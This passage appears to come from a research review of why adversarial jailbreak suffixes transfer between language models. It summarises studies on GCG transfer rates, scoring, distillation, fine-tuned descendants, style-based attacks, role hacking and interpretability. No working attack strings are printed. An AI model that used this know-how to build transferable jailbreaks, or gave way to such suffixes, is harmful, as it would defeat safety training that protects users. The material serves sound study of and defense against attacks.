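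To test this directly, a researcher could record two models' activations on the same ordinary text and fit a map from one set to the other. The next step would be to measure how a suffix shifts the first model's activations, translate that shift with the map, and add it to the second model's activations without the suffix. If the second model then complied, that would be evidence that corresponding changes produce the behavior in both. The map should be fitted on ordinary text because a flexible map fitted to the attack itself could make almost any two shifts appear to correspond.

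## Transfer tests across models

The theory shows how shared geometry could produce shared attacks, but not how often suffixes transfer in practice or between which models. The best-known figures come from Zou and colleagues, who in 2023 tried GCG suffixes on commercial chatbots whose weights they could not inspect.

### The 2023 results

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" optimized two suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third on those models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. It then tested the suffixes on 388 requests not used in the search. The table shows each attack's success rate on those requests.

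| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
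| Any of these four strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row counts a request as a success if at least one of the four strings worked. That is a reasonable measure of a model's exposure to a persistent attacker, but it overstates how well a single string transfers. If four strings each worked on 30% of requests, independently of one another, at least one would work on $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, of requests. The attack also had more chances to succeed against PaLM 2 than against the other models, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight of its replies and needed only one success.

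The success rates vary a lot, even between neighboring rows. Joining the suffixes raised the rate sharply on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the input and replied with requests for clarification. Almost all the attacks failed on Claude 2, although Zou and colleagues suspected that a separate content filter blocked some requests before they reached the model.

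Zou and colleagues also had an explanation for the high rates on GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, so it was in some sense a distilled version of ChatGPT, a student model that learned from a teacher's outputs. Attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer better between distilled models than between independent ones. The researchers proposed distilling other chatbots to see whether attacks on those improved too. They found that suffixes optimized on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's replies had the highest average success across a set of commercial models, but that average doesn't show whether Claude in particular became easier to attack.

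### What counts as a success

Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt by the model to carry out the request as a success, and said that deciding this might require human judgment. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) say that Zou and colleagues scored responses by searching for stock refusal phrases, a method they call brittle.

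Such a check can be wrong in both directions. In one example from Meade and colleagues, a model agrees to help with shoplifting but then explains how to avoid theft. This reply would count as a success if it contained none of the listed phrases. The list also includes words such as "illegal" and "unethical", so a harmful reply that warned the user about the law would count as a refusal.

Meade and colleagues instead used Llama-Guard, a language model trained to classify text as harmful or harmless. They compared its labels with their own on 256 replies and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama-Guard doesn't check whether a reply answers the request, so an irrelevant but toxic reply counts as a success. Because some models answer harmful requests anyway, they also subtracted the success rate without the suffix from the rate with it. If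 a model complies with 20% of requests without the suffix and 50% with it, they attribute 30 percentage points to the suffix.

### Failures on more carefully trained models

With this scoring, Meade and colleagues repeated the transfer test on 13 open chat models. They used the same groups of source models as Zou and colleagues and optimized three suffixes for each group. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had used in the search, which should have made success easier.

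Suffixes from Vicuna worked to some extent on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, and two of the three groups of sources produced some transfer to MPT-7B-Chat. But on six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, the average gain was close to zero for every group. Only these six had undergone safety training with preference optimization, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies. Attacks found by two other search methods also transferred poorly to them.

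Meade and colleagues conclude that their results differ from the 2023 results mainly because their study covers a wider range of models. When they copied the earlier setup, including the refusal-phrase check, they got similar rates on the four models that both studies had tested, so different scoring is not the main explanation. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which the earlier paper had not reported transfer results, still showed no transfer. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little to GPT-4.

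The way each study combined the results from its suffixes also affects the reported success rate. For open models, Zou and colleagues reported the best of three suffixes, while Meade and colleagues reported the mean. If one suffix works on 60% of requests and the other two never work, the first method gives 60% and the second 20%. The difference can be large because results vary so much between runs. For AutoDAN, a search method that produces readable text, Meade and colleagues found 47% success on Vicuna-7B, where the original paper reported 98%. The same strings succeeded 97% of the time on Guanaco-7B, so a string can work better on another model than on the one it was made for.

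Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, but this reflects the search more than the models' features. The result seems the most damaging one for the shared-features account because two models from one family, with similar training, should share features if any two models do. However, the suffixes often failed even on the models they were optimized on. Those optimized on the larger model gained only 4 points on that model itself, and of three optimized on both models together, two produced no harmful replies from either.

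The type of safety training also affected how vulnerable models were to attack. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on ordinary conversations together with replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. On standard tests, the resulting model refused harmful requests almost as reliably as preference-trained models did, but it was much easier to attack with suffixes. Preference optimization may not fully explain the difference, because a 1.3-billion-parameter model they trained with it was as vulnerable as its fine-tuned counterpart.

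A transfer rate therefore depends on at least three things: how well the attack string works on its source model, how vulnerable the target model is to attacks in general, and how closely the two models correspond. Of these, only the correspondence between the models is relevant to whether they share features.

### Similarity and transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, tried to isolate the correspondence between models. They applied 33 types of attack to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 inputs on 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They sampled several replies to each input, and a judge model scored each one from 0 for safe or irrelevant to 1 for harmful and fully helpful. This is stricter than checking for refusals, because evasive or useless replies score low. Angell and colleagues warn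 that weaker judges often count such replies as successes and so exaggerate transfer.

Let $J(p, r_j)$ be the judge's score for reply $r_j$ to the original request $p$. For an attack input $\tilde p$ with $m$ sampled replies, they define its strength $\mu$ and its success $\delta$ on a model as

$$\mu(\tilde p) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} J(p, r_j), \qquad \delta(\tilde p) = \max_j J(p, r_j)$$

Strength measures how reliably the input works, and success measures whether it worked at least once.

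They measured the similarity of two models on harmless prompts only. For each of 10,000 prompts, they recorded the activation at the last token, about four fifths of the way through the layers, and found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. If $G_f$ is the set of all pairs of a prompt and one of its neighbors in model $f$, the mutual nearest-neighbor similarity of models $f$ and $f'$ is

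$$\text{sim}(f, f') = \frac{|G_f \cap G_{f'}|}{|G_f \cup G_{f'}|}$$

If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbors on average, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. By chance alone, they would share about one of the 100, for a similarity of about 0.005. Like CKA, the measure doesn't change when the activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled.

The transfer tests measure how well an input's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the target, with $\delta$ above some threshold, was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that failed, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates successful inputs from unsuccessful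 ones perfectly.

Suppose four inputs have strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 on the source model, and the first and third succeed on the target. Of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, the success is stronger in all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.75. Angell and colleagues calculated the AUROC in both directions for each pair of models and took the average.

Models with more similar activations had higher transfer scores, and the relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Highly similar models never showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar models showed strong transfer, so similar activations seem to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. This fits the theory, in which two networks can share their best attack despite different geometry. However, the strong transfer between dissimilar models could also come from a general mechanism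 such as captured attention.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the inputs, so it can be close to 1 even if only a handful succeed on the target, provided that those few were the strongest on the source. A high AUROC is therefore compatible with the near-zero success rates that Meade and colleagues found on preference-trained models. The rankings for any two models are also likely to be somewhat similar, since some of the 313 requests are probably milder and some attacks are better than others.

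The larger difficulty is that similar models tend to have other things in common. Their developers may have used the same data or the same style of safety training, and the smaller models in a family are often distilled from the larger ones. Any of these could make two models fail on the same inputs. The correlation is good evidence against the idea that each model's weaknesses are purely its own, but weaker evidence that features are the cause.

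Few of the 33 attack types studied by Angell and colleagues are strings found by gradient search, so the results are mostly evidence about other kinds of attack. Many are readable texts, such as persona attacks, which ask the model to play a character. These transferred far more often than attacks that encode the request in a cipher. Angell and colleagues take this to mean that natural language acts on what models share, whereas ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. But a cipher attack also requires the target to decode the message, so differences in ability could explain part of the gap. It isn't clear whether optimized suffixes should transfer more like readable texts or ciphers, because they are made of ordinary tokens but don't read like natural language.

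### What the distillation experiment proves

To test whether similarity between models causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made models more similar and checked whether transfer increased, which is close to the test Zou and colleagues had proposed. Angell's team trained a student from one model family on a teacher's replies from another, using about 52,000 harmless instructions, so the student never saw how the teacher responded to a harmful request. They also mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals, because fine-tuning can weaken safety training.

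Similarity rose in all three student–teacher pairs. It rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, when Gemma 2 27B was distilled into Qwen2.5 14B. Those two models shared about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbors before distillation and about 59 after. Distilling one Llama model into another barely raised the similarity, perhaps because the two were already so similar.

Transfer from student to teacher rose too. Angell and colleagues found that inputs that were strong on the student had higher average success on the teacher in all three pairs. They also ran GCG on the students, and the suffixes it optimized after distillation transferred better than those it optimized before.

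The distillation experiment intervenes on the student directly, so it shows that training on a teacher's harmless replies can make suffixes found on the student transfer better to that teacher. It doesn't show that similar activations are the reason, because distillation also changes the student's behavior, including its tone, its typical openings and perhaps its readiness to comply with requests. A suffix search optimizes for a particular opening, so a student that phrases its replies like its teacher could yield suffixes that transfer better for that reason alone.

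The timing doesn't quite fit either. Similarity jumped early in training and then leveled off, while transfer kept changing without closely following it. Angell and colleagues suggest that the two don't match closely because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. If they are right, the similarity they measured is at best a rough proxy for whatever changed transfer.

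Another problem is that the transfer measure includes only inputs that pass a strength threshold on the student, and distillation changes which ones pass. Some students became safer against particular attacks. If fewer inputs pass after distillation, the rest may be the strongest, which are more likely to work on any model.

A rival explanation is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up traits of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to them. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) study this in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* by steering two teacher models and then distilling students from them on harmless data alone. If a teacher's weaknesses can pass to a student this way, transfer could rise because the student has acquired those weaknesses, with the similar activations as a by-product. It is less clear that subliminal learning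 happens between different model families, as it would have to here.

One way to separate these explanations would be to train the student on the same instructions but with replies from a third model, rewritten to match the teacher's style. If transfer to the original teacher rose just as much, style would be the likelier cause. A more direct test would hold the student's replies fixed and vary only how similar its activations are to the teacher's. The study's abstract appropriately claims only that distillation "systematically increases transfer".

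### From a released model to its descendants

The most closely related models are a released model and the versions other developers fine-tune from it. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of eight open chat models on five ordinary tasks, such as programming and arithmetic word problems. They optimized GCG suffixes on the released model and counted a suffix as successful only if it worked on both that model and its fine-tuned version.

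The transferred suffixes' average success rates ranged from 9.4% on descendants of Llama-2-13B-Chat to 39.6% on those of Baichuan2-7B-Chat, with 12.4% for Llama 3 8B and 30.0% for Qwen2.5 7B. Suffixes optimized directly on the descendants succeeded between 29.6% and 70.2% of the time, so the transferred attacks kept between a third and a little over half of the direct success rate. Suffixes from unrelated models did consistently worse. The soft prompts of Gupta and colleagues showed the same pattern.

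These models have between 7 and 13 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates can't be applied to the strongest models of 2026. In an informal talk recorded by the Bau Lab (2026), Angell remarked, from impression rather than measurement, that the simple attacks under discussion no longer work well on most models.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether the released model's activations predict which strings will transfer. They recorded the activations that each string produced in the released model and labeled the string by whether it also worked on a descendant. They then trained linear probes, which are classifiers that separate two groups along a single direction, with labels from four descendants and tested them on the fifth. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, accuracy rose with depth and settled at around 75% or higher from about the 15th layer onward. The probes worked even when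 the fifth descendant had learned arithmetic and the other four had not.

The significance of the probes' 75% accuracy depends on how many of the strings transferred. In the paper's main comparison, plain GCG suffixes from this model transferred 24.4% of the time. If the probes' data had the same proportions, a classifier that always predicted failure would be right about 76% of the time. If the data had equal numbers of successes and failures, 75% would be well above chance. Accuracy rose with depth, which suggests that the probes did detect something related to transfer, since a constant guess would score the same at every layer. Tan and colleagues also used the probes to guide a gradient search, and the average transfer rate for this model rose from 24.4% to 56.6%. The new search changed other parts of the objective as well, so the probes may not account for the whole increase. The probes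 also don't identify the features involved, unlike regressions that predict transfer from the refusal direction.

The starting models had already been through safety training, so their descendants could have inherited weaknesses from that stage as easily as from pretraining. Tan and colleagues propose a defense that raises further doubt about how much inherited features explain. Before fine-tuning, a developer secretly reorders the units inside each MLP layer and rescales the weights of the attention heads so that the changes cancel out. The altered model computes exactly the same function as the original and has the same residual stream. Yet their strongest transfer attack succeeded only 18.2% of the time on fine-tuned descendants of the altered Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 69.6% without the defense. Three other model families showed similar drops, with no noticeable loss of ability on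 ordinary tasks.

The difference must have arisen during fine-tuning, because rescaled weights respond differently to the same training steps. Two models can start with identical features, learn the same task about equally well, and still differ greatly in whether an earlier attack string works on them. This is hard to explain if transfer depends only on shared features.

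## What the optimized strings say

Reading the strings is another way to look for shared features. If a suffix acts on features that a model learned from text, some of its tokens should be recognizably related to those features. This is easiest to check in pre-chatbot work on models with only a few possible outputs.

### Triggers that match the training data

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) searched for short strings, called triggers, that would cause the same error on any input. One test used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The model decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral).

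Adding a single word before the hypothesis caused three such models to fail on almost all pairs where the hypothesis does follow. Accuracy on these pairs started at around 90%, and the five best trigger words lowered it by an average of 89 to 90 points. The search had used only two of the models, yet accuracy fell furthest on the third. One trigger, a negative pronoun, made a model label 99.4% of these pairs as contradictions.

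To find out why, Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word in the dataset's hypotheses goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word}) \, p(\text{label})}$$

The PMI is zero if the word and the label are independent. Suppose a word appears in 1% of hypotheses and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. By chance, 0.33% of hypotheses would be contradictions containing that word. If the real figure is 0.9%, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1.

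They then ranked all the words by PMI. All ten of the listed triggers for "contradiction" and eight of the ten for "neutral" were above the 97th percentile. The triggers for "entailment" mostly failed, and half of them fell between the 22nd and 85th percentiles. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models recognize entailment by the words that the two sentences have in common, which a fixed trigger can't increase.

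They also ran the test in reverse, skipping the search and putting words with the highest PMI for "contradiction" in front of hypotheses that follow from their premises. Each of three such words lowered one model's accuracy to below 4%. The attack could thus be predicted from the dataset's statistics, which is much better evidence than an explanation made up after seeing the string. The shared dataset also explains why the attacks transferred between models, since all three had learned the same shortcuts from it. Ilyas and colleagues gave a similar explanation for adversarial images.

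The match was weaker for models that answer a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. Each trigger contained a false answer, chosen in advance, with optimized words around it. Some of those words made sense, such as "because", which has the highest PMI of any word before the answers to "why" questions. Others never occurred near such answers in the data, and strings built from high-PMI words did only slightly better than the false answer alone. The models seemed to rely on the type of answer. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the "who", "when" and "where" triggers worked every time.

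These triggers also give an early hint about which parts of a string transfer. Deleting any token lowered the success rate on the model used in the search, but on a different model, deleting some tokens raised the success rate of the "why" trigger from 49.7% to 72.9%. The deleted tokens had evidently been fitted to the first model, while the rest exploited something both models had in common. Word order mattered more for some types of question than for others. Shuffling the words around the false answer cut average success from 31.6% to 1.7% for "why" questions, but only from 34.4% to 27.8% for "who" questions.

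Triggers became harder to interpret once the target was a model that writes text. Wallace and colleagues call their trigger for GPT-2, an early language model, nonsensical. It led to explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples from GPT-2 and 58 of 100 from a larger version. The trigger included the name of a racial group, but that name alone had this effect in only 2 of 100 samples, and the trigger still worked when other groups' names replaced it.

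### The contents of suffixes against chat models

In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) used GCG to make chat models, mainly Llama-2-7B-Chat, swear, accept false claims, reveal hidden instructions and misbehave in other ways. They recognized several tricks in the strings that people use on purpose. Many strings contained code or formatting commands, which were the most common means of changing the style of the reply. Some mixed languages. Others contained calls to action or appeals to authority, depending on the goal. Some also contained "glitch tokens", odd vocabulary entries with no evident role in the sentence.

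Some optimized strings opened a bracket without closing it, and the model began its reply by closing the bracket, as if it were still completing the user's text. Geiping and colleagues call this role hacking. Their explanation is more convincing than most interpretations of such strings because the replies show the predicted effect.

It's hard to say how common each kind of content is, because Geiping and colleagues identified the tricks by inspection, and later researchers describe these observations as qualitative. More importantly, the recognizable content may be unnecessary. When Geiping and colleagues allowed only non-Latin characters, which rules out English words and programming keywords, they still found a string that made Llama-2-7B-Chat swear in every sample. Another string, made entirely of non-alphabetic symbols, got the model to repeat its hidden instructions. Code and foreign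 words may well help when the search can use them, but attacks can produce the same behavior without them.

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) set a stricter test, using GCG to search for gibberish that would make a chat model produce one prescribed sentence. They tried this with 800 sentences on four models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families. The success rate on the model used in the search ranged from 13% to 81%, depending on the model and the source of the sentences. The gibberish often contained fragments related to the target. Some failures were also close to the target. For example, one string meant to produce a sentence about an album by a Russian pop group produced a sentence about an album by a different Russian band.

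The strings were fragile, though. Removing a single token brought the success rate below 20%, and removing punctuation brought it below 3%. A string that worked only by conveying a topic should still work without a comma. An exact sentence is a hard target to produce, so perhaps the recognizable fragments supplied the topic and the exact wording depended on the rest of the string.

Cherepanova and Zou also found that harmful sentences were no harder to produce than harmless ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate was 55% for toxic sentences and between 20% and 40% for encyclopedia articles, news headlines and emails. They suggest that safety training may not extend to such unusual inputs. However, the search did best on sources whose sentences were, on average, more predictable to the models, so the difference may have little to do with harm.

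### Harmless styles that weaken refusal

An experimenter can also start with a known feature and check whether it acts as an attack, instead of interpreting finished suffixes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with two writing styles in *Unleashing the Unseen*, first titled *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too*. They collected answers to harmless requests, had a model rewrite them as poems or structured points, and filtered out anything harmful. They then optimized suffixes to produce each style and added them to new harmless and harmful requests.

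| Style of the suffix | Model | Harmless requests answered in that style | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Structured points | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.8% | 67.8% |
| Poem | Mistral-7B | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Structured points | Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 88.3% |

Human readers and GPT-4 Turbo judged the style, and GPT-4 Turbo also judged the attacks on 520 harmful requests. They mostly agreed on style, but GPT-4 Turbo put the last style figure at only 38.4%. The results for Mistral-7B are less informative because its safety training is weak, so it might have answered some of these requests without any suffix.

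On Llama-2-7B-Chat, both suffixes imposed their style about equally well on harmless requests, but only the structured one overcame refusal. An unusual string can therefore strongly change the reply without overcoming refusal. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can easily refuse in verse, whereas a model writing a list of numbered steps is usually carrying out the request.

In a further experiment without suffixes, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the harmless answers and then gave them harmful requests. GPT-4o's rate of harmful replies rose from zero to 72.7% after training on structured points, compared with 4.9% after poems and 0.5% after ordinary harmless answers. The other models showed a similar gap between structured points and poems. The structured suffix is therefore unlikely to have worked only through some quirk of its tokens, because training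 on the same style had the same effect. These results are good evidence that a feature with no harmful content can make several models less likely to refuse.

Whether suffixes optimized as attacks use such features is a separate question. Zhao and colleagues optimized suffixes on harmful answers, then added them to harmless requests to see what else they changed. One suffix made of tokens turned 78.4% of the harmless replies into bullet points and had an attack success rate of 77.8%. Other suffixes led to repetitive replies, stories or bits of programming, but these were soft prompts, not text.

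Zhao and colleagues identified these styles by eye and admit that not every suffix had one. They also suspect that the bullet points came from the harmful answers used as targets, many of which give step-by-step instructions. A standard GCG suffix is optimized only for a short opening, so it is less likely to pick up the style of a whole answer. The experiment shows that an effective suffix can carry a recognizable feature, but not how often ordinary suffixes do.

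### Unreadable prompts that models can interpret

A string can also be unreadable to people and still convey a definite request. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started with an ordinary prompt $p^*$ and looked for a garbled prompt $p$ that would lead to the same replies. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]$$

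Here $d$ is a reply sampled after the original prompt. The divergence is zero when both prompts give every reply the same probability. For comparison, GPT-4 was shown the replies and asked to guess the prompt. For a request to describe how stars form, GPT-4's readable guess had a divergence of 16.3, while the garbled "twin" had a divergence of 4.4. Twins that started from GPT-4's guesses had a lower divergence than those guesses 92% of the time. When the search started from arbitrary tokens, the figure was only 54%.

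The twins transferred well to other models. Melamed and colleagues gave other models 100 twins optimized on Vicuna-7B and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies answered the original prompts. The share of replies with the top rating was 75% on Gemini Pro, 62% on GPT-4 and 36% on Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71% on Vicuna-7B itself. But these twins had started from readable guesses, and many still contained the main words of the request, which alone might explain the transfer.

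Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) included a control for this in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for garbled versions of a text that two models could translate back into the original. The search started from the text's own words, shuffled and mixed with exclamation marks, so this starting point served as a baseline. They then asked questions about the text in plain English. The table shows the average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4o, that they had not used in the search.

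| Questions about | Original text | Shuffled words with noise | Optimized string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The facts were about things that don't exist, so the models couldn't answer from memory. GPT-4o's accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose from 25% with the shuffled words to 53% with the optimized strings. The shuffled version contains all the original words, so words left over from the original can't explain the whole result. The search added something that other models could also use, although it may have done so partly by restoring useful word order.

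Duan and colleagues deleted each token in turn and measured how far the final activation moved. Ordinary words from the original text tended to matter most, and the results were much worse when the researchers excluded those words from the search. "Unnatural language" may therefore be a slightly exaggerated name for what is largely scrambled text with some helpful additions.

They also fine-tuned models on 1,000 garbled instructions paired with normal answers. In head-to-head comparisons, these models won between 47% and 52% of the time against models trained on readable instructions. Models trained with random tokens in place of the instructions, or with no instructions, did much worse. The advantage over these last two groups was less consistent on tests of knowledge and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B scored slightly higher after training with random or empty instructions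 than with garbled or readable ones, so some of what a model gains from this training doesn't depend on understanding the instruction.

These studies show that several models can recover the same meaning from a string that people find unreadable, which makes the shared-features account of suffixes more plausible. But the searches selected for strings that preserved a meaning. The attacker's loss doesn't, so a suffix could work without conveying anything.

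### Strings optimized for one internal feature

The search can also aim at the inside of a model. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted GCG to find text that strongly activates one chosen neuron or direction. If $f(t)$ is the strength of that activation on a string $t$ of $n$ tokens, they maximized

$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i} \log p(t_{i+1} \mid t_{\leq i})$$

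The second term favors text to which the model assigns high probability, and $\lambda$ sets that term's weight. With $\lambda = 0$, the search often returns gibberish. With larger values, the strings become more readable but usually activate the feature less.

In Pythia-12B, a model trained only to predict text, one neuron responded to phrases that introduce an example. The optimized strings included common abbreviations, a Spanish equivalent and several misspellings. Some strings combined two or three such phrases in ways people rarely write, and activated the neuron more strongly than ordinary text did. An odd string can therefore be an exaggerated version of a familiar cue. Suffixes might work similarly, by combining several fragments that each slightly favor compliance.

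This neuron was a favorable case, but even here the interpretation held only for strong activations, since many unrelated strings activated it at lower levels. Another neuron responded to words for components, numbered list items and a word expressing dependence, and Thompson and colleagues could not work out what these had in common. The result also depended on where the search began. Over 60 runs for the "example" neuron, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so the string from a single poor run could be misleading.

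Thompson and colleagues then searched for strings that activate random directions, 50 in each of seven layers. The search still found strings that moved the activations much further along these directions than any of 1,024 random prompts did. A random direction probably doesn't correspond to any one concept, so finding a string that strongly activates a direction is not evidence that the direction represents something meaningful.

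The researchers tried 32 replacements at each position to see which tokens affected a neuron's activation. A neuron in an early layer depended mostly on the last few tokens, while neurons in later layers also depended on earlier ones. The researchers didn't test whether shuffled strings still activated the neurons, or whether the strings activated similar features in other models. *ContextBench* (2025) extends the method from neurons to features found by sparse autoencoders, which are meant to correspond to a single concept more often than neurons do.

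### Meaning or noise?

If a string contains bits of code and several languages, a reader who already knows that it makes a model agree to a request will probably find a fragment that seems to explain why. Noise in the search makes such explanations even less reliable. An interpretation has little value unless it predicts what happens when someone changes the string.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) optimized ten-token prompts to make Pythia-6.9B continue with a particular harmless text. They took 208 prompts that worked and deleted tokens from each for as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. About 73% of the prompts could lose at least one token, and those lost 2.6 on average. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of the ones that remained. Much of what makes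 such prompts look strange therefore has no effect on the continuation, and is probably there because the search has to fill a fixed number of positions.

Next, they replaced each remaining token with 10,000 common alternatives. Some tokens were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others had only a few substitutes, which tended to be related in meaning, such as a country's name and its adjective. This partly contradicts Melamed and colleagues, who replaced tokens with a marker for unknown text and concluded that nearly every token matters. But the marker is an unusual input and could disturb the model whatever it replaces.

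The four researchers also marked which tokens looked important. The tokens they marked were harder to replace, with a median of 2 working substitutes compared with 15 for the rest. This answers the objection only in part, because the researchers could see the continuation while marking and may have favored words related to it. A stricter test would hide the continuation and include prompts that had failed.

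The most useful control repeated the experiments on ordinary English passages. On average, 61% of the tokens in these passages could be deleted without changing the continuation. Shuffling the tokens destroyed the effect of both kinds of prompt, leaving an overlap with the original continuation of 0.03 for the optimized prompts and 0.02 for the ordinary passages, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because ordinary passages also stop working when shuffled, a string's sensitivity to token order doesn't show that it exploits a quirk.

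How much word order appears to matter in optimized prompts depends on the measure and the model. Melamed and colleagues compared whole distributions of replies and found that optimized prompts for the Pythia models were much less sensitive to order than the originals. They found no clear difference for Vicuna, and the optimized prompts for Mistral were more sensitive than the originals.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to suffixes that overcome refusal. In the experiments by Rakotonirina and colleagues, the last token mattered most, and it usually formed a natural pair with the first word of the continuation. A suffix has no such direct link to the reply, because the chat template comes between them. The experiments also used harmless targets, and most of the models had no chat training.

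Rakotonirina and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which the optimized prompts that transferred best between models had a larger share of English words and depended less on word order than those that did not transfer. This fits the early result with the "why" trigger, which worked better on another model after Wallace and colleagues removed some of its tokens. In both cases, the parts of a string that transfer seem to be closer to ordinary language than the rest. If the same is true of jailbreak suffixes, deleting the tokens that look like noise should weaken a suffix more on the model it was optimized for than on other models.

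## Which internal features the strings activate

The model's reply depends on the activations that a suffix's tokens produce, and researchers can examine these activations directly. If the shared-features account is right, suffixes that look unrelated should change many of the same features.

### How researchers read activations

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and because of superposition a single number rarely corresponds to a single feature. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation $h$ in terms of a much larger dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each dictionary entry is, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the active entries:

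$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalizes activity in $z$, so only a few entries are active at once. Nobody chooses the entries' meanings in advance, so researchers usually have a language model describe the text that activates each entry most. These descriptions can be misleading. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports an entry related to refusal whose automatic label was about advertising and promotional content. The reconstruction is also imperfect, and a dictionary learned from ordinary text may represent nonsense especially badly.

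To build a concept vector, a researcher first chooses a concept, then collects texts that express it and texts that express its opposite, and subtracts the average activation on the second set from the average on the first, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. The cosine similarity between a new activation and this vector measures how strongly the activation expresses the concept. A high value doesn't prove that the model is using that concept, because vectors for related concepts point in similar directions. In *From Stories to Features*, the vectors for warmth and empathy had a cosine similarity of 0.94, so almost anything that changes an activation's similarity to one will also change its similarity to the other.

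An attribution graph tries to show how features affect one another. Its nodes are active features, and the weight of the arrow from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is roughly

$$w_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial u_j}{\partial a_i} \, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $u_j$ is the input to feature $j$. If $a_i$ is 2 and each unit of it raises $u_j$ by 0.3, the weight is 0.6. This is a linear estimate, so like the estimate that GCG uses to rank token swaps, it can be wrong about large changes, such as deleting a feature entirely.

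Errors in the dictionary also carry over to the graph. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) added correction terms for whatever its dictionaries missed. On ten samples, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions was about 0.001 with these terms and 47 without them. Part of the computation therefore depends on terms that have no interpretation.

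### Do different suffixes activate the same features?

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, took suffixes optimized on different models and compared the dictionary entries each activated most strongly. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the ratio of shared to total items, which Angell and colleagues also used for neighboring prompts.

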